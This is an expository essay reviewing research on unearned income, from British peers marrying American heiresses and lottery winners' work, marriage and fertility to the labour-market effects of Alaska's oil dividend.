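Cheap American wheat reached Britain by railway and steamship from the 1870s, and rents fell on many landed estates. Taylor reports that 100 daughters of American business magnates married into the British aristocracy in the four decades before the First World War, 60 of them to heirs. New York's old families had excluded many of these newly rich Americans, who gained a pedigree from a British title.

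Jennie Jerome, the daughter of a New York financier, brought a dowry of £50,000 when she married a duke's younger son in 1874. Two years later, Consuelo Yznaga brought £200,000 to her marriage with the heir to another dukedom. In 1895, the railway heiress Consuelo Vanderbilt married the Duke of Marlborough with a dowry of $2.5 million, or about £500,000. The dowries rose with the groom's rank, as they would if the brides' families were paying for rank, but three marriages are too few to show that they were.

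Taylor argues that falling rents left peers short of cash just when untitled landowners, whose daughters they had often married, could no longer afford large dowries. The 2021 study uses marriages of peers and their sons from 315 families, grouped by the husband's date of birth. The table covers only husbands who married foreigners or the daughters of untitled Britons. Most of the remaining brides in these marriages were daughters of officers, clergymen and other professional men.

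| Husband born | Probably married | Landed family (%) | Business family (%) | Foreign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–99 | 1813–32 | 46.3 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| 1800–19 | 1833–52 | 39.7 | 5.6 | 11.5 |
| 1820–39 | 1853–72 | 41.2 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| 1840–59 | 1873–92 | 33.8 | 4.2 | 16.2 |
| 1860–79 | 1893–1912 | 29.2 | 6.8 | 23.3 |

Taylor divided men born between 1700 and 1899 into ten groups and compared changes in the shares of different types of bride from one group to the next with changes in the price of wheat. The share of business brides moved in the opposite direction to the price all nine times, which would happen by chance about once in 500 tries. The share of landed brides moved with the price seven times out of nine. But the share of foreign brides, which matters most for the argument about heiresses, moved as predicted only four times, no better than chance. All the predictions hold for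 men born between 1800 and 1879, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Taylor singled out the period after seeing the results and because a rise in one share forces others down.

*Downton Revisited* (Taylor, 2026) offers better evidence from 6,018 dated marriages between 1840 and 1913. As wheat prices fell, American brides and brides from business families became more common, while brides from genteel professional families with little cash became less common. American brides increasingly married into the highest ranks, and brides from business families mostly into lower ones. But among peers of the same rank, the marriage choices of those with larger estates did not respond detectably more to wheat prices. This fits the theory poorly, since those peers presumably had more rent to lose.

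There is also some doubt about how badly peers needed the money. Bond and Morton, in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, studied the wealth hereditary peers left at death. They found no decline before the First World War and no link between peers' wealth and farmland prices. Both findings could be right if dowries helped keep these families rich, or if peers had plenty of capital but less income to spend.

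A duke who married a Vanderbilt also avoided the penalty in Cole and colleagues' model. His wife became a duchess and their son could inherit the title. A peer's daughter who married a commoner left the aristocracy, and her children were commoners. The peerage could therefore take in new money through its sons' wives without losing rank. Heirs still married within the aristocracy about twice as often as their younger brothers did. Among men born between 1840 and 1859, 36 per cent of heirs did so, compared with 17 per cent of younger brothers.

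### Marriage, childlessness and inheritance

Men in these families married late despite their secure incomes. Their average age at marriage was about 32 in the eighteenth century and 33 in the nineteenth, according to figures from the demographer T. H. Hollingsworth that Taylor cites. Hollingsworth's records cover the births, marriages and deaths of all peers and their children, according to Harmony's *British Peers, 1603-1959*. Nearly a quarter of the peers' daughters in Goñi's data never married, whereas almost all women in Qing China did. Younger sons may have had to establish a career first, and some daughters may have preferred staying single to marrying down.

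Family size depended partly on inheritance rules. Gobbi and Goñi (2021), in *Childless Aristocrats*, studied settlements, contracts in which an heir gave up the right to sell or divide the estate and reserved it for children not yet born. This restriction gave him more reason to want a child who would inherit the land.

Families that signed settlements might already have wanted children more, so Gobbi and Goñi used a difference between families that was close to random, the sex of the father's first child. Father and son normally signed at the son's wedding, if the father was still alive. When the first child was a girl, the heir was born later, and his father was more likely to have died before the wedding. This made the family less likely to sign, for reasons unrelated to how much the heir wanted children.

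Gobbi and Goñi found that settlements reduced childlessness to roughly its natural rate of 2 to 3 per cent, the level expected if only infertile couples had no children. About 17 per cent of peers were childless, which suggests that many rich couples without a settlement chose not to have children, or at least made little effort to. The study examines only whether couples had any children, so it does not show that settlements led to larger families. Peers' families became smaller in the later nineteenth century, as did those of other well-off Britons.

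### Power as well as income

Peers differed from other people in much more than their unearned income. Many owed their land to ancestors who had served a king, won a war or married well, and the Crown gave new titles mostly to men who were already large landowners. Peers also helped make laws that protected their incomes, including the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports until 1846. A landlord might be able to choose the local clergyman, sit as a magistrate and evict his tenants. Until the secret ballot of 1872, he could also find out how they had voted. Some of the deference he received probably came from fear, and psychologists would attribute it to dominance rather than prestige.

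Taylor's 2021 study covers only titles that were created before 1800 and still existed in 1900, so it leaves out families that died out in between. These families probably had fewer marriages and births, so leaving them out could make the aristocracy look better at preserving itself than it was.

Comparing brothers avoids some of these problems, because an heir and his younger brother had the same parents and much the same upbringing. But the heir got the title and the seat in the House of Lords as well as the rents, and any of these could explain why he more often married another aristocrat.

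## Lottery winners: work, satisfaction and the neighbours

A lottery prize, unlike a hereditary peer's inheritance, is only money, and chance decides who gets it. Most winners keep working but earn less than they otherwise would have, and large prizes leave people more satisfied with their lives for many years. Some neighbours of winners respond by buying cars and sometimes borrowing more than they can repay.

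### Using the luck of the draw

People who buy more tickets are more likely to win, and they may also differ from other people in their earnings or their feelings about work. Researchers therefore can't simply compare winners with everyone else.

Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001), in *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, compared people who won different amounts in a lottery, since players cannot choose the size of their prize. They surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s and got permission to use their Social Security records, which showed their earnings for six years before and after the draw. The sample contained 237 winners, whose prizes were paid in 20 yearly instalments, and 259 people who had won no more than $5,000. Only 42 per cent of the winners they approached responded, and winners of larger prizes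 were less likely to respond, which could bias the results.

In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues avoided this problem by using Swedish government registers, which covered about 200,000 players. They compared people only with others who had the same chance of winning a large prize. One such group was 1,509 people who had each won a single prize in the December 1990 draw of a bank savings scheme that paid prizes instead of interest. In a subscription lottery, they matched each big winner with up to 100 players of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets in the month of the win.

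*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) follows 90,731 lottery winners through American tax records and compares the earnings of those who had already won with the earnings of those who would win later. If the timing of a win is luck, the later winners' earnings show what the earlier winners would have earned without the prize. The two groups' earnings moved in parallel until the first group won.

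All three designs measure the effect of making one person richer while everyone else stays the same. The winner's friends still work, and a good job title still impresses strangers. The average prize in the American study was worth about $8,000 a year after tax if spread over the rest of the winner's life, which is within the range of several universal basic income proposals. But a basic income would go to the winner's friends too. If many of them stopped working, having a job might affect a person's standing less, and lottery studies can't show whether this would happen.

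### How much less winners earn

In Massachusetts, each extra dollar of yearly prize money reduced the winner's yearly earnings by about 11 cents, after Imbens and colleagues allowed for the unusual behaviour of the largest winners. In Sweden, a prize of a million kronor (about $140,000) reduced yearly earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5 per cent of the average. Earnings fell almost at once and stayed lower for at least ten years. Most of the fall came from winners working shorter hours. A prize of that size cut the working week by about 1.3 hours and reduced the share of winners with jobs by two percentage points.

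American winners cut back their work more. According to Golosov and colleagues, each $100 won reduced yearly earnings by about $2.30, and each $100,000 made the winner 3.7 percentage points less likely to have a job.

The Massachusetts figure has to be converted to present value before it can be compared with the others. The lottery there paid each $100 of prize money as $5 a year for 20 years, and winners' earnings fell by 11 per cent of each payment, or 55 cents a year. Because later payments are worth less than immediate ones, the 20 payments were worth about $82 at the time of the win, using the Swedish study's interest rate of 2 per cent. Earnings therefore fell by 67 cents a year for each $100 of present value.

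| Place | Typical prize | Whose earnings | Fall in yearly earnings per $100 won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | $635,000 over 20 years, before tax | Winner | $0.67 |
| Sweden | Mostly under $1,400, but large prizes drive the estimate | Winner | $1.07 |
| Sweden | As above | Winner and spouse | $1.31 |
| United States | $44,000 per adult, after tax | Winner and spouse | $2.34 |

The figures differ partly because the prizes differ in size. A worker on $35,000 a year who wins $5 million and quits loses only 70 cents of yearly earnings per $100 won. One who wins $44,000 and cuts back enough to earn $1,000 less a year loses $2.27 per $100. A low figure in the table can therefore occur even when many winners quit their jobs. In the American data, yearly earnings fell by less than $1 per $100 won for prizes above $1 million, and by more than $5.50 for prizes between $30,000 and $300,000. The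 second figure is surprisingly high, because a prize spread over the rest of a typical winner's life would provide only about $4.50 a year per $100. These winners may be spending the money faster, or the estimate may be too high.

The studies also measured different things. Imbens and colleagues counted prizes before tax, left out spouses' earnings and used Social Security records, which don't show pay above a ceiling. All three choices make the earnings response look smaller. When Golosov and colleagues used the same measures as earlier American studies, they got similar results.

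The gap between the United States and Europe remained even with comparable measures. Retirement customs may explain a little of it, but most winners were too young for them to matter much. An extra $100,000 made Americans aged 62 to 64 about five percentage points more likely to leave work for at least a year. Swedish winners over 50 showed no clear change, perhaps because Sweden's pension system steers most people towards retiring at 65.

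The results can also be expressed as an income effect, the change in behaviour caused by having more money while wages and prices stay the same. For each extra dollar of yearly unearned income, American households earned 52 cents less and spent 58 cents more. These add up to more than a dollar because the households also paid 11 cents less tax on their earnings. A Swedish couple who spread their prize over the winner's remaining life in the same way would earn roughly 30 cents less per dollar. So even in the United States, people used about half of their extra income to buy things rather than to work less.

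### Why many winners keep their jobs

Surveys have long asked workers whether they would keep working if they won enough money to live on. Furaker and Hedenus (2009), in *Gambling Windfall Decisions*, studied what Swedish lottery winners actually did. Fewer than 12 per cent had quit their jobs. About 24 per cent had taken unpaid full-time leave and 16 per cent had shortened their hours, with some doing more than one of these. The other 62 per cent had made none of these changes. The size of the prize substantially affected whether people took leave or cut their hours.

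Most winners can't afford to stop working, so the fact that they keep working doesn't show that they do it for the status. The median prize in the American study would provide only about $1,900 a year for life, and even a million kronor was only about six times the median Swede's yearly disposable income.

Forty-three winners in the Massachusetts study could easily afford to stop working. Each won more than $100,000 a year for 20 years. Their prizes averaged $160,000 a year, compared with average earnings of $17,300 in the year before the win. The table shows the share with any earnings from work.

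| | Year before the win | One year after | Four years after | Six years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 biggest winners | 70% | 49% | 33% | 33% |
| 259 people who won $5,000 or less | 69% | 68% | 61% | 57% |

More than half of the big winners who had been earning seem to have stopped within six years. A fifth of the 43 were already over 65 when they won, so some would have retired anyway. Still, most prizes are small, which is much of the reason ordinary winners keep their jobs.

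It does not explain why about 14 big winners were still earning after six years. They earned an average of about $20,600 a year, compared with about $24,700 for those who had been working before the win, so many of them must have been doing more than occasional work. Fourteen people are too few for firm conclusions, but they were plainly not working to cover basic living costs.

Habit might explain why some winners kept working for a while, but probably not why the rest stayed, since the share with earnings stopped falling after about four years. Winners may also have enjoyed their colleagues' company. This would fit the Swedish results, in which winners worked fewer hours but were no more likely to change employer or occupation. Those results fit a desire to keep their status equally well, because a surgeon can work three days a week without losing the standing that comes with the job.

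The Swedish study found no sign that winners used their money to move into jobs that are admired but badly paid. Some might do so if they wanted status from work, much as peers' younger sons went into the army and the church. Others might start businesses, but income from self-employment fell in both Sweden and the United States. Neither the Massachusetts study nor the Swedish one found a clear difference by college education in how much winners cut back on work. If winners wanted status from work, graduates should cut back less, since they tend to have more respected jobs.

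One American result is more favourable to the status explanation. An extra $100,000 made winners in the lowest quarter of incomes 5.2 percentage points less likely to have a job, compared with 2.3 points for those in the highest quarter. People with well-paid jobs may value the status these jobs give them. But $100,000 also replaces many more years of pay for a cleaner than for a lawyer. The highest-income group also gave up more than twice as much in earnings per dollar of unearned income.

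Status may well keep some winners at work, but these studies don't show that it does so more than companionship or habit. Asking winners why they work might not answer the question, because few people would say that they go to work to be looked up to. A better test would compare winners of the same large amount whose jobs paid the same but were respected to different degrees. Experiments that offer work to refugees and the unemployed test more directly whether a job has value beyond its pay.

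### More satisfied, but perhaps no happier

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. People who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had not, and the difference showed no sign of fading. The effect on happiness was significantly smaller. Lindqvist explains in Stockholm University's *Winning the lottery* that winners also tended to be happier, but the researchers could not distinguish this effect from zero.

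Life satisfaction is a judgement about one's life as a whole, whereas happiness is closer to how one feels day to day. A winner with no debts may be satisfied with life and still be bored. Winners became more satisfied with their lives largely because they were more satisfied with their finances. Similarly, in the earlier evidence, learning their income rank changed how people felt about their money more than how they felt about their lives. But a prize raises both income and rank among the neighbours, so the Swedish results can't show which made winners more satisfied.

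The survey also included a mental health index, with questions about anxiety, sleep, feeling important and being able to solve everyday problems, according to Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*. The effect on this index was also significantly smaller than on life satisfaction. That gives little reason to think that winning makes people feel much more important, though an index that combines several answers could hide a change in one of them.

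*Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), by the psychologists Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 people from the same areas and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners and their neighbours rated themselves about equally happy, but the winners took less pleasure in ordinary events. The accident victims were less happy than either group, though not as unhappy as one might expect. The popular claim that lottery winners end up no happier than people paralysed in accidents comes from a misreading of this study.

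The study is weak evidence even for what it found. It relied on winners' memories of how happy they were before winning, and the World Database of Happiness' *Study Brickman et al. (1978)* records that 48 per cent of the winners did not take part. With only 22 people in each group, a difference in happiness had to be about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, which is twice the gap in life satisfaction between the top and bottom of the British income ranking.

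Brickman and colleagues explained their results by adaptation, arguing that people get used to good fortune and that everyday pleasures seem dull next to the thrill of winning. Replication Index (2026) objects that adaptation cannot explain why some people stay happy for decades, such as couples who are still glad to be together after 50 years. The Swedish gain in life satisfaction is also hard to reconcile with complete adaptation. But the 1978 study measured happiness, and the much better Swedish study did not find a clear effect on happiness either. The popular version is wrong mainly because it suggests that money makes no lasting difference to how people judge their lives.

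### The car next door

Every week the Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postcode and awards cash and a new BMW to the people there who hold tickets. A postcode has about 19 households on average, and about a third of them typically win, receiving the equivalent of about eight months' income. Their neighbours without tickets get nothing but can see what the winners buy.

Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors*, found that winners spent more, mainly on cars and other durable goods. Non-players who lived next door to winners also spent more on cars than non-players elsewhere. Since these neighbours had won nothing, their extra spending can't be an income effect. *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock* (2008), an earlier version of the study, also found that winners' neighbours did more exterior home renovation.

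Veblen's theory of conspicuous consumption would predict this, because cars and house fronts are status markers that everybody in the street can see. But seeing a new car might also give neighbours the idea of replacing their old one, without any wish to keep up. Most of the winners sold their BMWs, which suggests that they valued the money more than any rank the car brought. A prize BMW may also be a poor status marker when the whole street knows how its owner got it. Six months after the draw, the winners were no happier and their neighbours no less happy, so any loss of rank the neighbours felt did not noticeably affect their mood.

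Some Canadians seem to have suffered more from a neighbour's lottery win. *Does Inequality Cause Financial Distress?* (Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick, 2016) studied winners in very small neighbourhoods, with 13 households on average. Each extra C$1,000 in a winner's prize raised later bankruptcies among close neighbours by 2.4 per cent. Bankruptcy is rare, so the absolute increase is small. If 50 in every 10,000 neighbours would have gone bankrupt anyway, an extra C$1,000 would raise the number to about 51.

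Neighbours who went bankrupt after someone nearby won a larger prize owned more valuable houses, cars and motorcycles, but did not have more in cash or pensions. The researchers attribute this to conspicuous consumption, because other people can see houses and vehicles but not savings. Lending practices might also explain part of it, since banks will lend for a house or a car but rarely for a pension. The published version, *Peers' Income and Financial Distress* (2020), finds that these bankrupt neighbours had taken on more secured debt, meaning loans backed by property, but not more unsecured debt.

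After the win, the neighbours also put more money into speculative investments such as shares, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute. They took these risks even though their own incomes had not changed. Few people would see the shares, so these neighbours may have been trying to become as rich as the winner rather than just look rich.

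## Lottery winners: marriage, divorce and children

Men with higher earnings are more likely to marry, but the money may not be the only reason, because a good salary is also a sign that a man is able, reliable and likely to go on earning. Winning a lottery is not a sign of any of these things, so researchers can use lottery prizes to test whether money by itself helps someone find a spouse. Single winners in Sweden, the United States and Taiwan were more likely to marry than similar people who had won less. But each of them had become richer than other single people nearby, an advantage that nobody would gain from a payment made to everyone.

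### Swedish men marry and have more children

*Fortunate Families?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) covers 88,124 draws involving Swedish players aged 18 to 44. The draws come from the bank savings scheme and subscription lottery also used in the research on earnings, and from a scratch-card game called Triss. Triss players who uncover three matching symbols go on a daily television show to draw a prize. Some draw a lump sum of between 50,000 and 5 million kronor, and others a monthly payment lasting 10 to 50 years. Triss supplied only 1,846 of the draws but about three-quarters of the variation in prizes that the estimates depend on, so the results are mainly about large sums.

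The table shows the effect of winning a million kronor (about $140,000), compared with players who had the same chance of winning but won less.

| | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarried men who married (percentage points) | +2.9 | +4.7 | +3.3 |
| Unmarried women who married (percentage points) | +1.2 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| Married men who divorced (percentage points) | −2.0 | −4.3 | −6.4 |
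| Married women who divorced (percentage points) | +3.7 | +2.3 | −0.3 |
| Extra children per 100 men | +2.1 | +4.3 | +5.6 |
| Extra children per 100 women | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.8 |

About 16 per cent of unmarried men who won very little married within five years, so an extra 4.7 percentage points is an increase of 30 per cent. The effect after ten years is smaller and not statistically significant, which suggests that some of the men would have married later anyway. Male winners had an average of 0.056 more children after ten years, an increase of about 14 per cent. Cesarini and colleagues calculate that changes in marriage and divorce account for 20 to 40 per cent of the extra children.

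The extra marriages came mainly from men whose incomes had been below the median. Winning raised single people's chances of moving in with a partner by about as much as it raised their chances of marrying, so the extra marriages were probably not only between couples who already lived together.

Winning had no statistically significant effect on marriage or births among women. But the differences between men and women were not significant either, so the study does not show that money matters less to women's chances of marrying. The gap in births came mostly from winners over 35, when many women find it harder to have children. Among younger winners, there was no clear difference between the sexes.

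### Americans marry and have children sooner

In *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility* (2025), Bulman, Goodman and Isen used the tax records of more than 888,000 Americans who won state lotteries between the ages of 25 and 44. For unmarried winners, each $100,000 won raised the chance of being married a year later by 2.7 percentage points, roughly doubling the usual number of new marriages in a year. The increase was 2.4 points for men and 3.0 for women.

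After five years the effect had shrunk to 1.2 points. About half of the decline came from new marriages ending in divorce, and the other half from people who had won less now marrying too. The five-year estimate was 1.5 points for men and 0.7 for women, and only the men's was statistically significant. Bulman and colleagues emphasise that men and women responded similarly, which is clear for the first three years but less so by the fifth.

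Prizes of $10,000 to $50,000 had little effect on marriage, while prizes of $250,000 to $500,000 raised the chance of being married a year later by 8.8 percentage points. Prizes of more than $1 million had no larger effect. In the first year, the effect was about twice as large for winners without investments as for those who had some. Among winners under 35, the effect was still 2.4 percentage points per $100,000 after five years, but among those aged 35 to 44 it had almost disappeared.

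Tax savings on the prize probably don't explain most of the effect on marriage. The saving from marrying was largest in the year of the win, but the effect on marriage was larger in each of the next three years. Most of the new couples also hadn't lived at the same address before the win.

For each $100,000 won, winners without children became 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a baby in the year after the win, compared with a normal chance of about 4.5 per cent. After five years, winners had no more children in total than they would have had without the win. The estimate rules out an increase of more than about one child per 100 winners for each $100,000. Only prizes above a million dollars seemed to raise the total, by about seven children per 100 winners, and that result was barely statistically significant.

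Winners who had a baby early were less likely than other new parents to be working or studying, so the money may have helped them stay at home. But five years is too short to measure completed fertility, since someone who won at 25 was only 30 at the end of that period.

### Taiwan and a common scale

Tsai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Fertility*, followed more than 400,000 Taiwanese winners aged 20 to 44. A prize of 5 million Taiwan dollars (about US$165,000) raised marriage rates by 3.8 percentage points, with the increase coming entirely from single men. Winners had 0.06 more children each within six years, an increase of about 20 per cent. Most of the extra births were first children, and higher marriage rates accounted for about 29 per cent of the increase in births.

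Winners who were already parents spent some of the money on their children. They became more likely to send a child to study abroad or to buy a home in a neighbourhood where more young people went to leading universities. Homes in such neighbourhoods are positional goods, so a payment to every family would mostly raise the prices of those homes.

To compare countries, Cesarini and colleagues expressed the results as the effect of a $100,000 after-tax win, measured five years later. They also pooled the national estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

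| Effect of $100,000 after five years | Sweden | United States | Taiwan | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarried winners now married (percentage points) | +2.4 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| Men only | +3.5 | +1.5 | – | – |
| Women only | +0.3 | +0.7 | – | – |
| Married winners still married (percentage points) | +0.5 | −1.0 | – | −0.7 |
| Men only | +3.2 | −0.6 | – | – |
| Women only | −1.9 | −1.6 | – | – |
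| Extra children per 100 winners | +2.1 | +0.1 | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Men only | +3.1 | +0.3 | – | – |
| Women only | +0.6 | −0.3 | – | – |

The pooled increases in marriage and births are statistically clear, but the pooled effect on staying married is not. The Taiwan figures come from the first version of the study (Tsai, Han and colleagues, 2022), in which the large prizes averaged about 19 million Taiwan dollars (more than US$600,000). These figures are low because very large prizes have less effect per dollar. The newer version, which leaves out the largest prizes, implies that each US$100,000 raises marriage by about 2.3 percentage points and adds about 3.6 children per 100 winners, though over six years. Using it would probably raise the pooled estimates.

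The marriage estimates for the three countries are close enough that chance could explain the differences. The birth estimates are further apart. The length of the follow-up cannot explain this, because the table uses five years for every country. The winners' ages don't seem to explain it either, since Bulman and colleagues also looked at Americans in their early twenties and found no larger effect on births.

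Bulman and colleagues also repeated their marriage analysis with a range of prizes similar to Sweden's and still found no difference between men and women. They therefore attribute the contrast with Sweden to differences in law and society. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the cost of raising a child, access to credit, and the link between marriage and births may matter. These explanations are plausible, but three countries are too few to test them.

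The longest follow-up is of an 1832 lottery in which the state of Georgia gave away land. Winners typically received a plot worth about five years of an unskilled labourer's wages. According to Cesarini and colleagues, a study of the draw found that winners had 0.18 more children than losers over the next 18 years. That period is long enough to approximate completed fertility, but farm children could also work the land, so they were worth more economically to their parents than children are to most lottery winners today.

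### Who keeps the prize after a divorce

Swedish wives who won a million kronor were 3.7 percentage points more likely to divorce within two years. Since 4 per cent of married women who had won little divorced in that time, this nearly doubled the risk. After ten years the difference had disappeared, so the money probably hastened the end of marriages that were already failing. The increase came from women with below-median incomes, some of whom may have wanted to leave but been unable to afford it.

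The effect on Swedish husbands is much less certain. Winning seemed to reduce their risk of divorce within ten years by 6.4 percentage points. But the reduction shrank to 0.8 points when Cesarini and colleagues included winners up to the age of 64, and to 2.2 points when they excluded prizes above 4 million kronor. They give the result little weight.

It matters which spouse wins, which may seem odd if couples divide the prize equally when they divorce. If either Anne or Bob wins $100,000 and they then divide it equally in a divorce, each leaves with $50,000, so a win by Anne makes it no easier for her to leave than a win by Bob would.

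Swedish law divides a couple's property equally on divorce by default, but about 11 per cent of married couples sign an agreement that can change this. In roughly 30 per cent of married couples with children who separated, one spouse had at least 80 per cent of the wealth both before and after separating. Married lottery winners also keep about two-thirds of the prize in their own names. A winner who divorces can probably expect to leave with more than half.

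American evidence supports this explanation. Some states require divorcing couples to split a lottery prize equally, while others let judges decide the split. Bulman and colleagues found that winning increased divorce only where judges could divide the prize unequally. In those states, each $100,000 won made married winners 1.6 percentage points less likely to be married five years later.

Golosov and colleagues, using many of the same tax records, found that winning reduced divorce, but they compared winners only with people who won later. Bulman and colleagues found that even people who won very small prizes became more likely to stay married after the win than people who had yet to win. A few thousand dollars could hardly have caused this, so the two groups must have differed in something other than money. Comparing winners of large prizes with winners of small ones removes this problem,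 which makes Bulman and colleagues' finding more convincing.

### Earned and unearned income

Cesarini and colleagues converted each prize into the yearly income it could provide for 20 years, to compare it with the ordinary incomes of Swedes in general. Marriage, divorce and births mostly varied with prizes and with ordinary income in similar ways, and both were linked more strongly to marriage for men than for women. This suggests that well-paid men marry more partly because of the money itself, not only because of the abilities that helped them earn it.

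A pay rise increases the income a parent gives up by staying at home, but a lottery prize does not. Studies of changes in earnings, such as those that follow job losses, generally find that men with higher earnings marry more and have more children, while many find the opposite for women. The Swedish and American lottery studies found no such negative effects on women. The prospect of giving up pay and a career, rather than the independence that money brings, therefore probably discourages some well-paid women from marrying or having children. An unconditional livelihood would resemble a prize in this respect, since nobody would lose it by staying at home with a baby.

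This doesn't prove that prizes make people more attractive, because winners may simply feel ready to marry or be able to pay for a wedding and a home. American winners' new spouses tended to earn somewhat more than the researchers would have expected for people like the winners. Swedish women who won also married men with higher incomes, although Swedish men who won did not marry higher-earning women. Spouses would have little reason to earn more if winners had only become more willing to marry, which hints that prizes may also make winners more attractive. But this evidence is weak because relatively few Swedes in the study married after winning.

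### Overtaking rivals or having enough

A lottery prize could help a man marry because he now has enough money to start a family, or because he has more money than his rivals. The sociologist Valerie Oppenheimer emphasised the first reason. She argued that couples delay marriage while their economic prospects are uncertain, and that people expect men in particular to show they can support themselves before marrying. Other researchers emphasise rank, because husbands tend to rank higher economically among men than their wives do among women.

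Two imaginary towns, Enough and Rank, illustrate the difference. Each has ten single women and ten single men, and the men have savings of $10,000, $20,000 and so on up to $100,000. In Enough, every woman would marry a man who has at least $50,000. In Rank, only six of the women want to marry, and they marry the six richest men. At first, the same six men marry in both towns. Now suppose that the poorest man wins $100,000, or that every man receives $100,000.

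| | Marriages in Enough | Marriages in Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody receives money | 6 | 6 |
| The poorest man wins $100,000 | 7 | 6 |
| Every man receives $100,000 | 10 | 6 |

The lottery winner marries in both towns. In Rank he takes the place of the man with $50,000, who now stays single. This displacement would barely affect the results of a lottery study, because the study compares winners with a large number of other players and does not follow the few men each winner overtakes. The measured effect would be the same in both towns, although paying every man would produce four extra marriages in Enough and none in Rank.

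Marriage probably depends both on having enough money and on having more than rivals. If half of the pooled effect comes from overtaking rivals, giving everyone $100,000 would raise the share of single people married five years later by about 0.6 percentage points instead of 1.2. The increase could be smaller still, because the amount people need to marry may rise when everyone is richer. House prices would probably go up, and families like those in the Gulf might come to expect more expensive weddings.

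The lottery results do not show how much of the effect comes from having more money and how much from being richer than other people. Poor men respond most in Sweden, but a large prize both gives a poor man enough to marry on and moves him past many rivals. Prizes above $250,000 add little in the United States, perhaps because $250,000 is enough to start a family, or because it already makes a young winner richer than almost everyone of the same age. Cesarini and colleagues say their data cannot separate the two explanations. They add that if men have more children because they have become more attractive than other men, the estimates for births are probably an upper limit on the effect of a general rise in wealth.

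Spain's Christmas lottery is a little closer to a shared windfall, because a single province sometimes sells all the tickets that win the top prize. As many as 1,720 tickets then pay €400,000 each. Pérez and Muñiz (2024), in *Household structure decisions and positive wealth shocks*, found that births and divorces rose in these provinces but found no conclusive effect on marriages.

Most people in a winning province still win nothing, so this doesn't clearly favour rank. The divorce estimates also look too large. In an average province of about 900,000 people, they imply around 800 extra divorces in the second and third years, or nearly one for every two winning tickets. That is hard to believe, even though players often share tickets and there are therefore more winners than tickets. Alaska's dividend is a better test of what happens to births when nearly everyone gets the money.

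## The Alaska dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents an equal yearly share of the earnings from an oil-financed investment fund. Nobody has to work, look for a job or prove need to get this dividend, and children receive as much as adults. It can therefore show how people respond to a universal and lasting payment, but it is far too small to show how they would live without work.

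Alaska's state budget was $124 million in 1969, and by 1981 its oil revenue alone was $3.7 billion, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). Legislators had quickly spent an early windfall of nearly $900 million, and in 1976 voters created the Permanent Fund to save part of the state's oil money. At least a quarter of the state's mineral income goes into the fund, and the legislature can spend the earnings but not the principal.

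The dividend has ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. Someone who received every payment from 1982 to 2024 got $52,831 in total. In 2024 the state paid 624,489 people, or 84 per cent of the population. New residents have to wait a year, and people recently in prison for a felony do not qualify.

The latest payment is $1,200, including $200 of energy relief (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). The federal poverty guideline for one person in Alaska is $19,950 (Federal Register), so the payment covers about 6 per cent of it. A family of four receives $4,800, or 12 per cent of its guideline. The fund is worth $91.9 billion and passed $3.8 billion to the state in its latest financial year (Alaska News, *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows*,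 2026). Even if the state had divided all $3.8 billion among dividend recipients, each would have received about $6,100.

### A synthetic Alaska

There is no group of similar Alaskans without the dividend to compare recipients with. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, instead compared the state with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states. They chose the weights so that the average resembled the real Alaska from 1977 to 1981 in its employment rate, its industries, and its residents' age, sex and education. No weight could be negative, and the weights had to add up to one. The estimated effect of the dividend in any later year is

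A − (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + …),

where A is Alaska's employment rate that year, S₁ and S₂ are the rates in other states, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights.

Suppose 64 per cent of Alaskans had jobs before the dividend, compared with 60 per cent of people in one state and 68 per cent in another. Giving each of these two states a weight of one half produces a synthetic rate of 64 per cent. If their rates later rise to 62 and 70 per cent, the synthetic rate rises to 66 per cent. If Alaska's rate is then 65 per cent, the estimated effect of the dividend is to make Alaska's employment rate one percentage point lower than it would otherwise have been.

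The synthetic Alaska for employment combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. The one for part-time work was mostly Nevada and Wyoming. The table shows the average difference between the real and synthetic Alaskas from 1982 to 2014.

| | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a job (percentage points) | +0.1 | −3.0 to +3.3 |
| Share of people working part-time (percentage points) | +1.8 | +0.4 to +3.2 |
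| Share of people working or looking for work (percentage points) | +1.2 | −1.9 to +4.2 |
| Weekly hours of people with a job | −0.8 | −1.8 to +0.2 |

Employment was about the same as before the dividend, but part-time work was 17 per cent more common. The increase was largest among married women, at 3.5 percentage points, and the estimate for men was small and not statistically significant. Some full-time workers may have cut their hours, or people without jobs may have taken part-time ones.

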